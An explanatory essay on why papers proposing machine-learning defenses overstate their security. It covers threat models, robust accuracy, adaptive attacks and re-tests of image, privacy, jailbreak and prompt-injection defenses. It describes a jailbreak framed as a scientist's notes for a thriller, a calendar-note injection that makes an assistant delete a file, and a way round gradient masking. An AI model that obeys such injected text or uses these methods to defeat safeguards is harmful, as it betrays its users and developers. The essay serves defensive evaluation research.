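# Why published AI defense papers overstate their security

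## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

In machine learning security, a defense is a method for keeping a model's behavior correct when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Some defenses retrain the model on known attacks, some add warnings to its instructions, and some use a guardrail, which is a separate filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. A paper that proposes a defense reports how well it held up under attack, and the result is often close to perfect. Other researchers then attack the same defense and get a much worse result. This was already usual for image classifiers when Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published advice on testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 recent defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of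 them, though most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero.

### Attacks on images and on language models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who has broken more than 30 published defenses, gives a simple example in his blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). Brightening some pixels in a picture of a handwritten 7 and darkening others, in a carefully chosen pattern, makes a simple digit classifier label it a 0, though a person still sees a 7.

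In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to produce output that its developer forbids. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with a prompt that asked for dangerous technical information in the form of a disillusioned scientist's private notes, to be used as a prop in a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing the user's work. For example, a user might ask an assistant to move a calendar appointment when the calendar data contains a planted note about a new company policy that requires every rescheduling to be logged by deleting a certain file. The injection succeeds if the assistant deletes the file.

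### Threat models

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because no defense stops an attacker who can do anything. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel without limit can replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 0, and the classifier would be right to call it a 0. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim is usually either impossible or trivial to refute.

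For images, the usual limit is a cap on how much any single pixel may change, written as a bound $\varepsilon$ on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or max norm, of the change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a cap of 0.3 lets the attacker brighten a black pixel (0.0) to dark gray (0.3) at most. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, offer a good example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy with a cap of 0.031, against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Anyone can test this claim. An attack that needs a cap of 0.1 may be a useful discovery, but it does not disprove the claim.

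Text has no such natural limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers almost always let a jailbreaker type anything, because the output is forbidden whatever the input was.

A robustness claim depends on what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker may change. An attacker with white-box access has the model's full internals and can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model towards a mistake. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which may include the model's confidence scores. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but not vice versa.

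### Robust accuracy, and why a test overestimates it

The standard measure for image classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is altered in the worst way the threat model allows. In symbols, for a classifier $f$, test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed alterations:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

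The bracket equals 1 if the classifier gets the altered image right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The minimum uses the worst alteration for each image, so one successful alteration among billions makes that image's score 0. The sum then averages the scores over images.

Finding the minimum exactly requires searching every allowed alteration of every image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that under the usual caps this is NP-hard, and in practice infeasible at scale, even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling is not an adequate substitute, because an attacker deliberately searches for failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

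Researchers therefore run attacks, which are search procedures that try only some of the alterations in $\Delta$, chosen because they look promising. The most harmful alteration they find can't be more harmful than the worst one in $\Delta$, so any finite set of attacks gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Adding another attack can lower this bound or leave it unchanged, so any error from incomplete testing makes the defense look more robust than it is.

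A model's accuracy on a random sample of unaltered images may come out too high or too low, and a bigger sample brings it closer to the true value. By contrast, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states formally that the risk measured under a particular attack is biased below the true risk. Testing on ten times as many images with the same weak attack makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

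Suppose a defended model correctly classifies 1,000 images when no one is attacking it. Attack A fools the model on 300 of them, and attack B fools it on 400. Only 150 images fool the model under both attacks, so together the attacks fool it on 550.

| Attacks in the test | Images on which the model fails | Reported robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 300 | 70% |
| B alone | 400 | 60% |
| A and B, worst result for each image | 550 | 45% |

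All three rows describe the same model, and all the measurements are correct. The third comes closest to the definition, because a real attacker who fails with A will try B. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues therefore both tell authors to count an image as lost if any attack in the test succeeds on it. Averaging the two attacks would be worse than reporting B alone, because the result, 65%, doesn't match any attacker's best effort. Averages can mislead in the same way for language models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs 30 jailbreak methods against ten models. The average success rate against GPT-5.1 is 29.5%, but individual methods range from 0% to 94%.

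Real results can look like the example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard battery called AutoAttack. They tested it on a defended classifier that scored 79% on unaltered images. One attack left accuracy at 79%, and the others reduced it to 40%, 32% and 20%. When an image counted as correct only if all four attacks failed on it, accuracy was 18.5%, whereas the paper that proposed the defense had reported 52.4%. A standard battery can still overstate robustness. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built new combinations of attacks and ran them on 45 top defenses from the public RobustBench leaderboard. For 29 of them, they found lower accuracy than any previously known.

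For some models, a proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds on a given input, and the share of inputs for which the proof works is the lower bound. For one digit classifier in Croce and Hein's tests, the proof covers 93.32% of inputs and the classifier is still correct on 93.96% under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. For most models, though, certified methods give a lower bound far below the true value or cannot run at all, so readers have only the upper bound from attacks to rely on.

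Papers on language models mostly report attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, where lower is better for the defense. This measure can also overstate security, because an attacker free to choose the best attack will succeed at least as often as the measured rate. The rate should also be compared with the rate for the undefended model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defenses, a standard fixed attack succeeds only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense in place, so even a defense that does nothing would get a near-perfect score on that attack.

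### Why the attacker gets to know the design

When choosing which attacks to test, security researchers follow a rule from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Designs leak, and academic defenses are published. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, but Carlini and colleagues say it must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

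Under Kerckhoffs's principle, testing must assume that the attacker knows the defense's design and will choose an attack after seeing it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. A static attack set is a list of known attacks collected before the defense existed. These attacks became known because they worked against other systems, so their failure against a new defense is weak evidence of robustness. They may fail for incidental reasons. For example, a defense may scramble the gradients that an attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples.

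For prompt injection, results differ greatly between fixed and adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that reword the model's instructions. The fixed attacks of a common benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search procedure that revised its attempts in response to the defended model's behavior succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller but still serious gap, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50% of the time against defenses that score well on fixed ones. In *AutoDojo*, however, the adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one, mainly against defenses that the fixed attack already beats. This is a reason to run both attacks and count whichever succeeds more often.

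Kerckhoffs's principle also rules out capping the attacker's computing time, which can make a defense look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues see no gain in robustness if an attack takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another but succeeds equally often. Nasr and colleagues accept that the computation an attack requires can be a real protection, as it is in cryptography, but only when it exceeds what current technology can deliver. That limit is far beyond a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

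### Refuting a claim and confirming it

Even if a team does all of this properly and every adaptive attack fails, it has not shown that the defense works. Herley (2016) gives the general argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. One break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the absence of break-ins could equally mean that nobody can break in or that nobody has managed it yet. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not prove the password safe or refute the prediction that a thief will eventually guess it.

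Herley also separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a measure is enough to keep you safe, which a single successful attack refutes. The second is that you need the measure to be safe. Refuting that would take a system that is known to be secure without the measure, which nobody can observe. Defense papers make the first kind of claim, which is to their credit because evidence can correct it.

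For an image classifier with a fixed test set and a cap on pixel changes, the set of allowed images is finite, so a complete search could confirm a robustness claim, but it would take too much computation. If the claim is that a chatbot will never produce certain content, whatever anyone types, nobody can list all the inputs a complete search would have to cover. Proofs only partly solve the problem, because a certificate holds only for the inputs its authors checked, and only while the attacker stays within the stated limit.

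A failed attack is therefore ambiguous, so it matters how a paper reports one. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, does this carefully. It tested an adaptive attack that learns from its own successes. Against most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. A less scrupulous paper could have reported those runs as a success rate of zero. *RAISED* leaves them out of its results, on the ground that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and restricts its claim to attacks chosen independently of the defended model. An adaptive attack cannot refute this narrower claim, but the claim covers only attackers who ignore the defense. Carlini and colleagues regard resisting such attackers as a bare minimum that suggests nothing about later attacks.

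### Overstatement

A re-evaluation is a later test of a published defense, usually by other people. Overstatement is the robustness a paper reports minus the robustness left after the strongest known re-evaluation. Both figures must refer to the same threat model. If the evaluation in the worked example had used only attack A, the paper would have reported 70%. A later team that added attack B would have found 45%, so the overstatement would be 25 percentage points.

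Overstatement can be measured because it includes only the error that somebody has already found. Measuring the full error would require knowing the model's true risk, which nobody can compute. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the risk that an attack reveals the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Overstatement can grow when a better attack arrives, and for a defense that nobody has re-tested it is unknown, not zero. Many defenses have not been re-tested. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defenses, one re-evaluated them.

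An honest team can overstate its results by a wide margin, because a bug in the attack code can make a weak defense look strong, and people who have spent months building a defense are inclined to believe it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence of this. It broke thirteen defenses published at leading conferences, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Every team had released its code or supplied it on request, and when Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams, all but one, which never replied, acknowledged that the new attacks worked. People hiding a known weakness would be unlikely to share code that could expose it, so honest error explains these cases well enough, though thirteen hand-picked papers cannot show that nobody ever cheats.

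Researchers disagree about why the errors are so frequent and so large. Many blame the difficulty of building an attack strong enough to expose a weak defense. Rando and colleagues add that language models have made the problems vaguer, so authors and critics may not agree on what counts as a successful attack. Others blame the publication process, in which weak tests help authors publish and reviewers let wrong claims through. Still others reject these explanations and argue that critics judge defenses too harshly, by the standard of an attacker few systems will ever face.

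Many researchers hold more than one of these views. In one blog post, Carlini guesses that people fail to realize how hard the problem is, and also faults reviewers who were unable to do the work correctly or too overworked to do it. The explanations predict different outcomes, though. If difficulty is the main cause, better guidance and tools should shrink the gap. If the main cause is that authors gain from weak tests, guidance alone should do little, and the gap should close only when somebody else runs the test.

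## What happened when published defenses were tested again, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2025, six papers each re-tested five or more defenses, and the attackers got past the defense in 55 of 57 cases. But the six teams chose their targets differently and used different standards for calling a defense broken, which affects what the result implies about the many defenses that nobody has re-tested.

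### Image classifiers

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect the altered images and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven recent papers and broke them all. They described their targets as all the existing detection methods.

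They tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it existed, one who knew how it was trained but could not see inside it, and one with white-box access. They aimed for attacks that left the detector no better than chance at telling adversarial images from normal ones, then measured how much more the attacker had to alter each image to get that result. For five of the ten detectors, the attacker needed no extra alteration.

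Some of the detectors had performed very well against the attacks tested in their original papers. One, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of normal images. An attack designed to evade it did so completely. Another detector worked only because the border pixels in the standard collection of handwritten digits are nearly always black, and existing attacks often changed them. On color photographs, the same method found no difference between normal and adversarial images.

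The two detectors that were hardest to evade came from the same paper. To evade either one, an attacker had to alter images of digits about 85% more. On photographs, one detector required no extra alteration, and the other required 95% more, but the photographs altered to evade the second detector often still looked the same as the originals.

The papers that proposed these detectors had rarely included attempts to attack them. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine papers that all argued for robustness against an attacker with full access. It has the best sample of any re-evaluation because Athalye and colleagues took every defense accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, except two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine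 is a borderline case because it proposed a way to study adversarial examples and was not intended as a defense.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from standard attacks without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. One defense randomly resizes and pads each image. Its paper reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. The new attack reduced accuracy to zero. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9%. The partly broken defense was Defense-GAN, a similar cleaning method, where the attack succeeded on 45% of images.

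Thermometer encoding, which changes how the network represents pixel brightness, made the model weaker when added to adversarial training, a method that trains a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under attack for the combination, but the re-test found 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%.

The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training. One, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. The other kept 15% at about half that limit, close to the 16% its paper had reported. Mądry's method keeps more than 70% at the smaller limit, so the second defense was weak, but its paper was accurate because it reported the result of a strong attack.

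For the next large re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at one of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and wanted each to illustrate a distinct idea. If they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they took only one. They report results for all thirteen that they initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says less formally that the thirteen "looked interesting". He counts only three whose authors had not tried an adaptive attack.

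All thirteen defenses failed to some degree, but the size of the overstatement varied widely. An ensemble of classifiers based on error-correcting codes fell from 57% robust accuracy to 5%, an overstatement of 52 percentage points. Another ensemble fell from 48% to zero. Mixup inference, which averages a model's answers over blends of the input with other images, had one of the smaller overstatements. Its strongest version fell 13 points, from 57% to 43.9%. The same model scores 42.5% without mixup inference, so the defense added almost nothing, and most of the originally reported robustness came from adversarial training.

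A few defenses still gave some protection. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, had 15% accuracy under attack. Accuracy did not fall further when the attackers removed the reconstruction step, which suggests that the trained model itself is somewhat robust. For a set of adversarially trained detectors, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 30% to 11% in one mode and from a claimed 55% to 37% in another. In most cases, though, Tramèr and colleagues could reduce the defended model's accuracy to that of a model without the defense.

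Ten of these teams had attacked their own defense and failed to break it. One team, which had built a detector of adversarial speech recordings, had tried three kinds of attack, including one close to the attack that eventually worked. The re-test corrected several details of that attack and reached 100% success. It needed only slightly more distortion than an attack on the undefended system, 46 units instead of 41. So readers could not tell whether a paper's claim was sound just because it included an adaptive attack.

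### Privacy defenses

Re-tests outside image robustness have given similar results. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defenses against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Four came from peer-reviewed work that aimed to protect privacy. The fifth was a general training method, included because it defeats standard attacks for incidental reasons. They left out several well-known defenses that other researchers had already broken.

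The usual measure of a privacy defense is the share of training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of records that were not used in training. Aerni and colleagues object to averaging this over everyone. They describe a "defense" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and protects everyone else perfectly. It scores better as the dataset grows, though that one person never has any privacy. Ordinary models have the same problem in a milder form. In one experiment with a standard image classifier, an attack identified 4% of training images on average but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

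They therefore planted images that resemble the most exposed ones, such as mislabeled pictures, and measured leakage only on those. Leakage was between two and more than fifty times higher than on randomly chosen images. A method that trains its final model only on synthetic images had seemed the most private of the five, but it ranked second worst in this test, where the attacker identified 72% of the planted images.

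Much of this gap comes from the new measure rather than from stronger attacks. HAMP, one of the five defenses, scrambles the confidence scores a model outputs. A standard attack on it identified 2.1% of training images, and an attack adapted to the defense nearly tripled that. Switching to the planted images raised the figure to at least 30%. Overstatement, as defined earlier, compares two figures for the same threat model, so only the first increase clearly counts. Aerni and colleagues would reply that the average was never a sensible measure of privacy, because a person whose record leaks gains nothing from the safety of other people's records. That is a good argument, but it shows that the original papers chose the wrong measure, which is a different fault from applying a measure badly.

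Aerni and colleagues' comparison with DP-SGD, an older method, is harder to dismiss. DP-SGD adds noise during training and can provide a mathematical privacy guarantee, but it usually makes the model much less accurate. The researchers reduced the noise until the guarantee was meaningless and accuracy was competitive. On the planted images, each of the five defenses with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this version of DP-SGD.

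### Language models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses against prompt injection. To get a representative and practical set, they chose from three groups: detectors, changes to the model's input, and extra training. They built the defenses into two agents (language models that can use tools such as email) and ran 100 test cases on each. They tested only six defenses on the second agent because the other two did not suit its design.

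With no defense, a fixed set of injections succeeded 56% of the time against one agent and 9% against the other. Most defenses lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. Adaptive attacks then succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both agents. One detector had flagged 61% of the fixed injections, but it flagged 1% of the adaptive ones against the first agent and 10% against the second.

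The study compares weak and strong attacks on the same setup, not a paper's claim and a re-test, so it does not measure overstatement directly. Both agents also used small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to the agent and the defense. The study does show that the second agent's 9% was weak evidence of its security, since more than half of the stronger attacks still succeeded against it with defenses added.

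Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, and for each one they used the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks were gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked every success by hand to exclude any that the automatic scoring had wrongly counted.

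Three of the defenses add or adjust instructions in the model's prompt. The re-tests of two are described above, and the third, a prompt tuned to block jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time. Three others train the model on known attacks. Meta SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on a common benchmark of agent tasks, but the new attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Circuit Breakers, which aims to interrupt harmful output as the model produces it, failed every time.

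Another four are guardrails. Three of them, including a commercial Google product, let through more than 90% of attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%, the lowest rate of the 12 defenses. The last two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly does not know. One of these, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions, which would suggest that an injection is controlling it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

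On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The 12 results cannot be ranked against each other, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's own test procedure, and those procedures differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, states more generally that reported reductions in attack success are not directly comparable across attacks, models, judges and budgets.

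Two neighboring fields have produced similar reports. Machine unlearning tries to delete particular knowledge from a trained model. Nasr and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 as evidence that unlearning methods, like image defenses, regularly fail under re-testing. Tamper resistance aims to keep a model's safeguards working after its developer has published the weights and anyone can retrain it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) called its method the first to be robust under the attacks considered. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its conclusion about this type of defense in its title, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defenses erode when the attacker keeps training. These later results do not strictly contradict the 2024 claim, which covered only the attacks in its own evaluation, but a developer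 deciding whether to publish a model's weights would need a broader claim.

### Re-tests from 2026

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) retested JBShield, a jailbreak defense that reads a model's internal activity and flags a prompt only if it finds signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. The original JBShield paper had reported a 0% success rate for attacks adapted to the defense on one widely used model. Derya and Sunar built a different attack that suppresses only the sign of harmful content. On the same model, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful one.

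They then proposed a replacement and reported that their strongest attack on it succeeds only 7% of the time, using 13 times the computation. Like JBShield before the re-test, the replacement has a low attack success rate reported by its own developers and no outside check.

Two papers from August 2026 complicate the idea of a failed re-test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-evaluates several jailbreak defenses with an attack that searches for fluent text tailored to each one, whereas some of the original papers had used attacks that produce gibberish. The new paper says its test is harder than any the defenses had faced before and that its results are "not a correction of the original papers". That is a fair description for papers that stated which attacks they had used, but less fair for any that claimed general robustness.

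The other paper, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), finds that the share of a system's refusals attributable to a guardrail depends on what text the guardrail reads during the test. With the attack, prompts, defense and judge unchanged, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four settings or none, depending on that text. A stronger attack would not have exposed this kind of overstatement, so counts of broken defenses may miss some misleading results.

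At least one recent re-test found that a defense held. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's actions from outside the model, so the model does not have to recognize an injection. Progent's original evaluation already included adaptive attacks, and the re-test extended it to an open-weight model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attack was adapted and 2.6% afterwards.

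This evidence is encouraging but weak. The results are preliminary (n = 3), and an adaptive attack that does worse than the one it replaces may just be a poor attack, so the higher figure, 4.2%, is the one to quote. The same paper notes that Progent and similar systems tended to block legitimate actions on another benchmark.

### Who chose the defenses

The table counts a defense as broken if the re-test got past it fully or partly. In the rows for Zhan and colleagues and for Aerni and colleagues, "broken" does not always mean a published figure was wrong.

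| Re-evaluation | Purpose of the defenses | Tested | Broken | Most resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detecting adversarial images | 10 | 10 | Two detectors that required about 85% more alteration of digit images |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Resisting adversarial images | 9 | 7 | Two forms of adversarial training, whose claims held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Resisting or detecting adversarial images and audio | 13 | 13 | A few that kept part of their robustness |
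| Aerni and colleagues, 2024 | Hiding who is in the training data | 5 | 5 | HAMP, which still leaked about 10 times as much as a DP-SGD baseline |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Stopping prompt injection | 8 | 8 | None below 50% attack success |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Stopping jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | 12 | PIGuard, at 71% attack success |
| Derya and Sunar, 2026 | Stopping jailbreaks | 1 | 1 | JBShield, at 46.2% attack success on average |
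| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026 | Stopping prompt injection | 1 | 0 | Progent, at 4.2% attack success or less |

In total, 56 of the 59 defenses counted in the table were broken. Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both tested at least two of the same defenses, a commercial detector and the trick of repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, so the table covers at most 57 different defenses.

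A small group of people did most of this work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the six large re-evaluations, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote three. At least one of them worked on every paper except that of Zhan and colleagues, and the other five papers cover 49 of the 57 cases in the six. Mądry, whose defense survived in 2018, co-wrote the 2020 paper. By 2025 the group had moved into industry. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

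It seems unlikely that the table repeats a mistake in a method these researchers shared. An attack either fools the model or it doesn't, and all but one of the 2020 teams accepted that their defenses had been broken. Researchers outside this group have also reached the same results. Tramèr and colleagues note that another team independently published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defenses they tested. According to Derya and Sunar, two other researchers broke both released Circuit Breakers models with 100% success, though their attack interferes with the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user cannot do. Zhan and colleagues broke the two defenses that appear twice in the table before Nasr and colleagues did.

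The choice of targets is a bigger problem, because none of these teams chose defenses at random. Experienced attackers can often tell from a paper where a defense is weak, and they may prefer targets they expect to break. A team that fails to break a defense also has less to publish than one that succeeds. Both effects would make defenses look weaker in the table than they are across the field.

Other choices work in the opposite direction. Tramèr and colleagues skipped defenses they expected to fail in the same way as one already on their list, and Aerni and colleagues skipped defenses others had already broken. The image defenses from 2018 and 2020 had also all passed peer review at leading conferences. Carlini writes that many of the defenses posted online have obvious flaws and never pass that review. He also doesn't seem to have sought easy targets in 2020, since he says he had expected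 to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved.

### What this implies about untested defenses

The number of defenses that nobody has re-tested is much larger than the number in the table. Carlini estimated in 2020 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each most recently received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses against adversarial examples. That makes 150 to 300 submissions in one round, in one branch of the subject. Some were surely resubmissions of rejected papers, but the round still contained several times as many defenses as the table, which covers nine years of re-evaluations.

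If "systematically" means that the errors run in one direction, then defense papers do systematically overstate their security, for the mathematical reason given earlier: incomplete testing can make a defense look more secure than it is, but never less. The table adds little support for this, because no re-test could have shown a defense to be more secure than its paper reported.

Whether most defense papers overstate their security by a lot depends on the defenses that nobody has re-tested. Suppose there are 100 comparable defenses, and a team re-tests 13 and breaks them all. The results alone show only that at least 13 of the 100 are breakable. If the team had chosen the 13 at random, it could say with 95% confidence that at least 80 or so are breakable.

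Only very strong selection could produce the table from a field of mostly sound defenses. If half of all defenses were sound and the 2020 team had chosen without regard to strength, the chance of picking thirteen breakable ones in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. To get that result by selection, the team would have needed to recognize the weak defenses almost perfectly in advance. Experts may be good at this, but the papers' own authors and reviewers had missed the weaknesses, and Carlini himself expected better results.

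The 2018 study avoided this problem by covering every eligible defense at one conference. It found that seven of nine papers had overstated their robustness. With so few papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%, even if they were a random sample from similar conferences. Liu and colleagues also did not select for apparent weakness when they re-tested 45 leading defenses, and they lowered the known accuracy of 29. All 45 had already faced a standard set of attacks, so this result shows how much error remains after a decent outside test and can't be used to estimate the rate among papers that have had none.

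On this evidence, an image defense from around 2018 to 2020 that claims high white-box robustness, but has no proof and no outside test, is more likely than not to have overstated its robustness. The same is probably true of an untested language-model defense that reports near-zero attack success on a fixed list of attacks, since Nasr and colleagues broke defenses of that kind in all four families they tried. The table provides little evidence about certified defenses, which the 2018 study excluded, or about papers that claim only a modest improvement. Attackers have less reason to go after a modest claim, and the table's one clear example, the 16% claim from 2018, was accurate.

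The three defenses that held up had all already faced serious attacks from their own authors. But the 2020 study showed that such testing is not a reliable sign of a sound defense.

Testing a random sample of defenses would give a much better estimate of the overall share that can be broken. According to Carlini, four people spent two months breaking the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. At that pace, a similar team could re-test 30 randomly chosen defenses in about five months and estimate the share to within about 18 percentage points.

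## The view that evaluation is technically hard: how a weak attack looks like a strong defense

The most charitable explanation for overstatement is that good attacks are hard to build. Carlini and colleagues called this difficulty "a large contributing factor" in the failure of so many defenses. They add that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. A mistake in attack code makes the defense look better, so its developers have less reason to look for it than for most programming mistakes, which make the result worse.

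### How the search works

A gradient-based attack starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and changes it in small steps. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly would raise the loss. The small color photographs in a common test collection have 3,072 brightness values each, and one gradient calculation gives a direction for all of them at once. The attacker moves each value a short distance in its direction, pulls back any that have gone past the cap, and repeats from the new image. In the standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), each step is

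$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change (+1, −1 or 0), and Proj enforces the cap.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks a model by making small changes to an input that raise the model's loss, up to a cap on the total change, until the model gives a wrong answer. A defense can make this search fail by removing the wrong answers within the cap, which is real robustness, or by leaving them in place and making the gradients useless for finding them, which is gradient masking. PGD fails in both cases, so the paper reports the same high accuracy.

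### An example with one pixel

Suppose a model classifies a single pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $x - 0.45$, and it outputs "light" if the score is zero or more and "dark" otherwise. The pixel's brightness is 0.53, the correct answer is "light", and the attacker can change the brightness by at most 0.1, to any value from 0.43 to 0.63. Values below 0.45 make the model output "dark". If the loss is the negative of the score, its gradient is −1 everywhere. PGD with a step size of 0.03 moves to 0.50, 0.47 and then 0.44, where the attack succeeds.

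Now the defender rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth before computing the score, with 0.45 rounding up. Every value from 0.45 to just under 0.55 becomes 0.5, so moving $x$ slightly from 0.53 doesn't change the score. The gradient there is exactly zero, so PGD stays at 0.53 no matter how many steps it takes, and the measured robust accuracy is 100%.

The attacker can still reach the value 0.44. It rounds to 0.4, which gives a score of −0.05, so the model answers "dark". Rounding stops the attack, but it doesn't change the model's answer for any brightness. Values of 0.45 or more still give "light", and all others still give "dark".

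To get around this, the attacker rounds as usual when computing the model's answer but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is then −1 again.

| Step | Brightness under plain PGD | Brightness with the corrected gradient | Corrected value after rounding | Model's answer to the corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.5 | Light |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.5 | Light |
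| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.5 | Light |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.4 | Dark (wrong) |

Tramèr and colleagues found a real defense that contained a step almost as empty as this one. The defense, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in effect took the logarithm of an exponential, which mathematically returns the original number but on a computer made the gradients unstable. Removing this step and choosing a more stable loss lowered accuracy from 57% to below 20%, and repeated attempts at each wrong label lowered it to under 5%.

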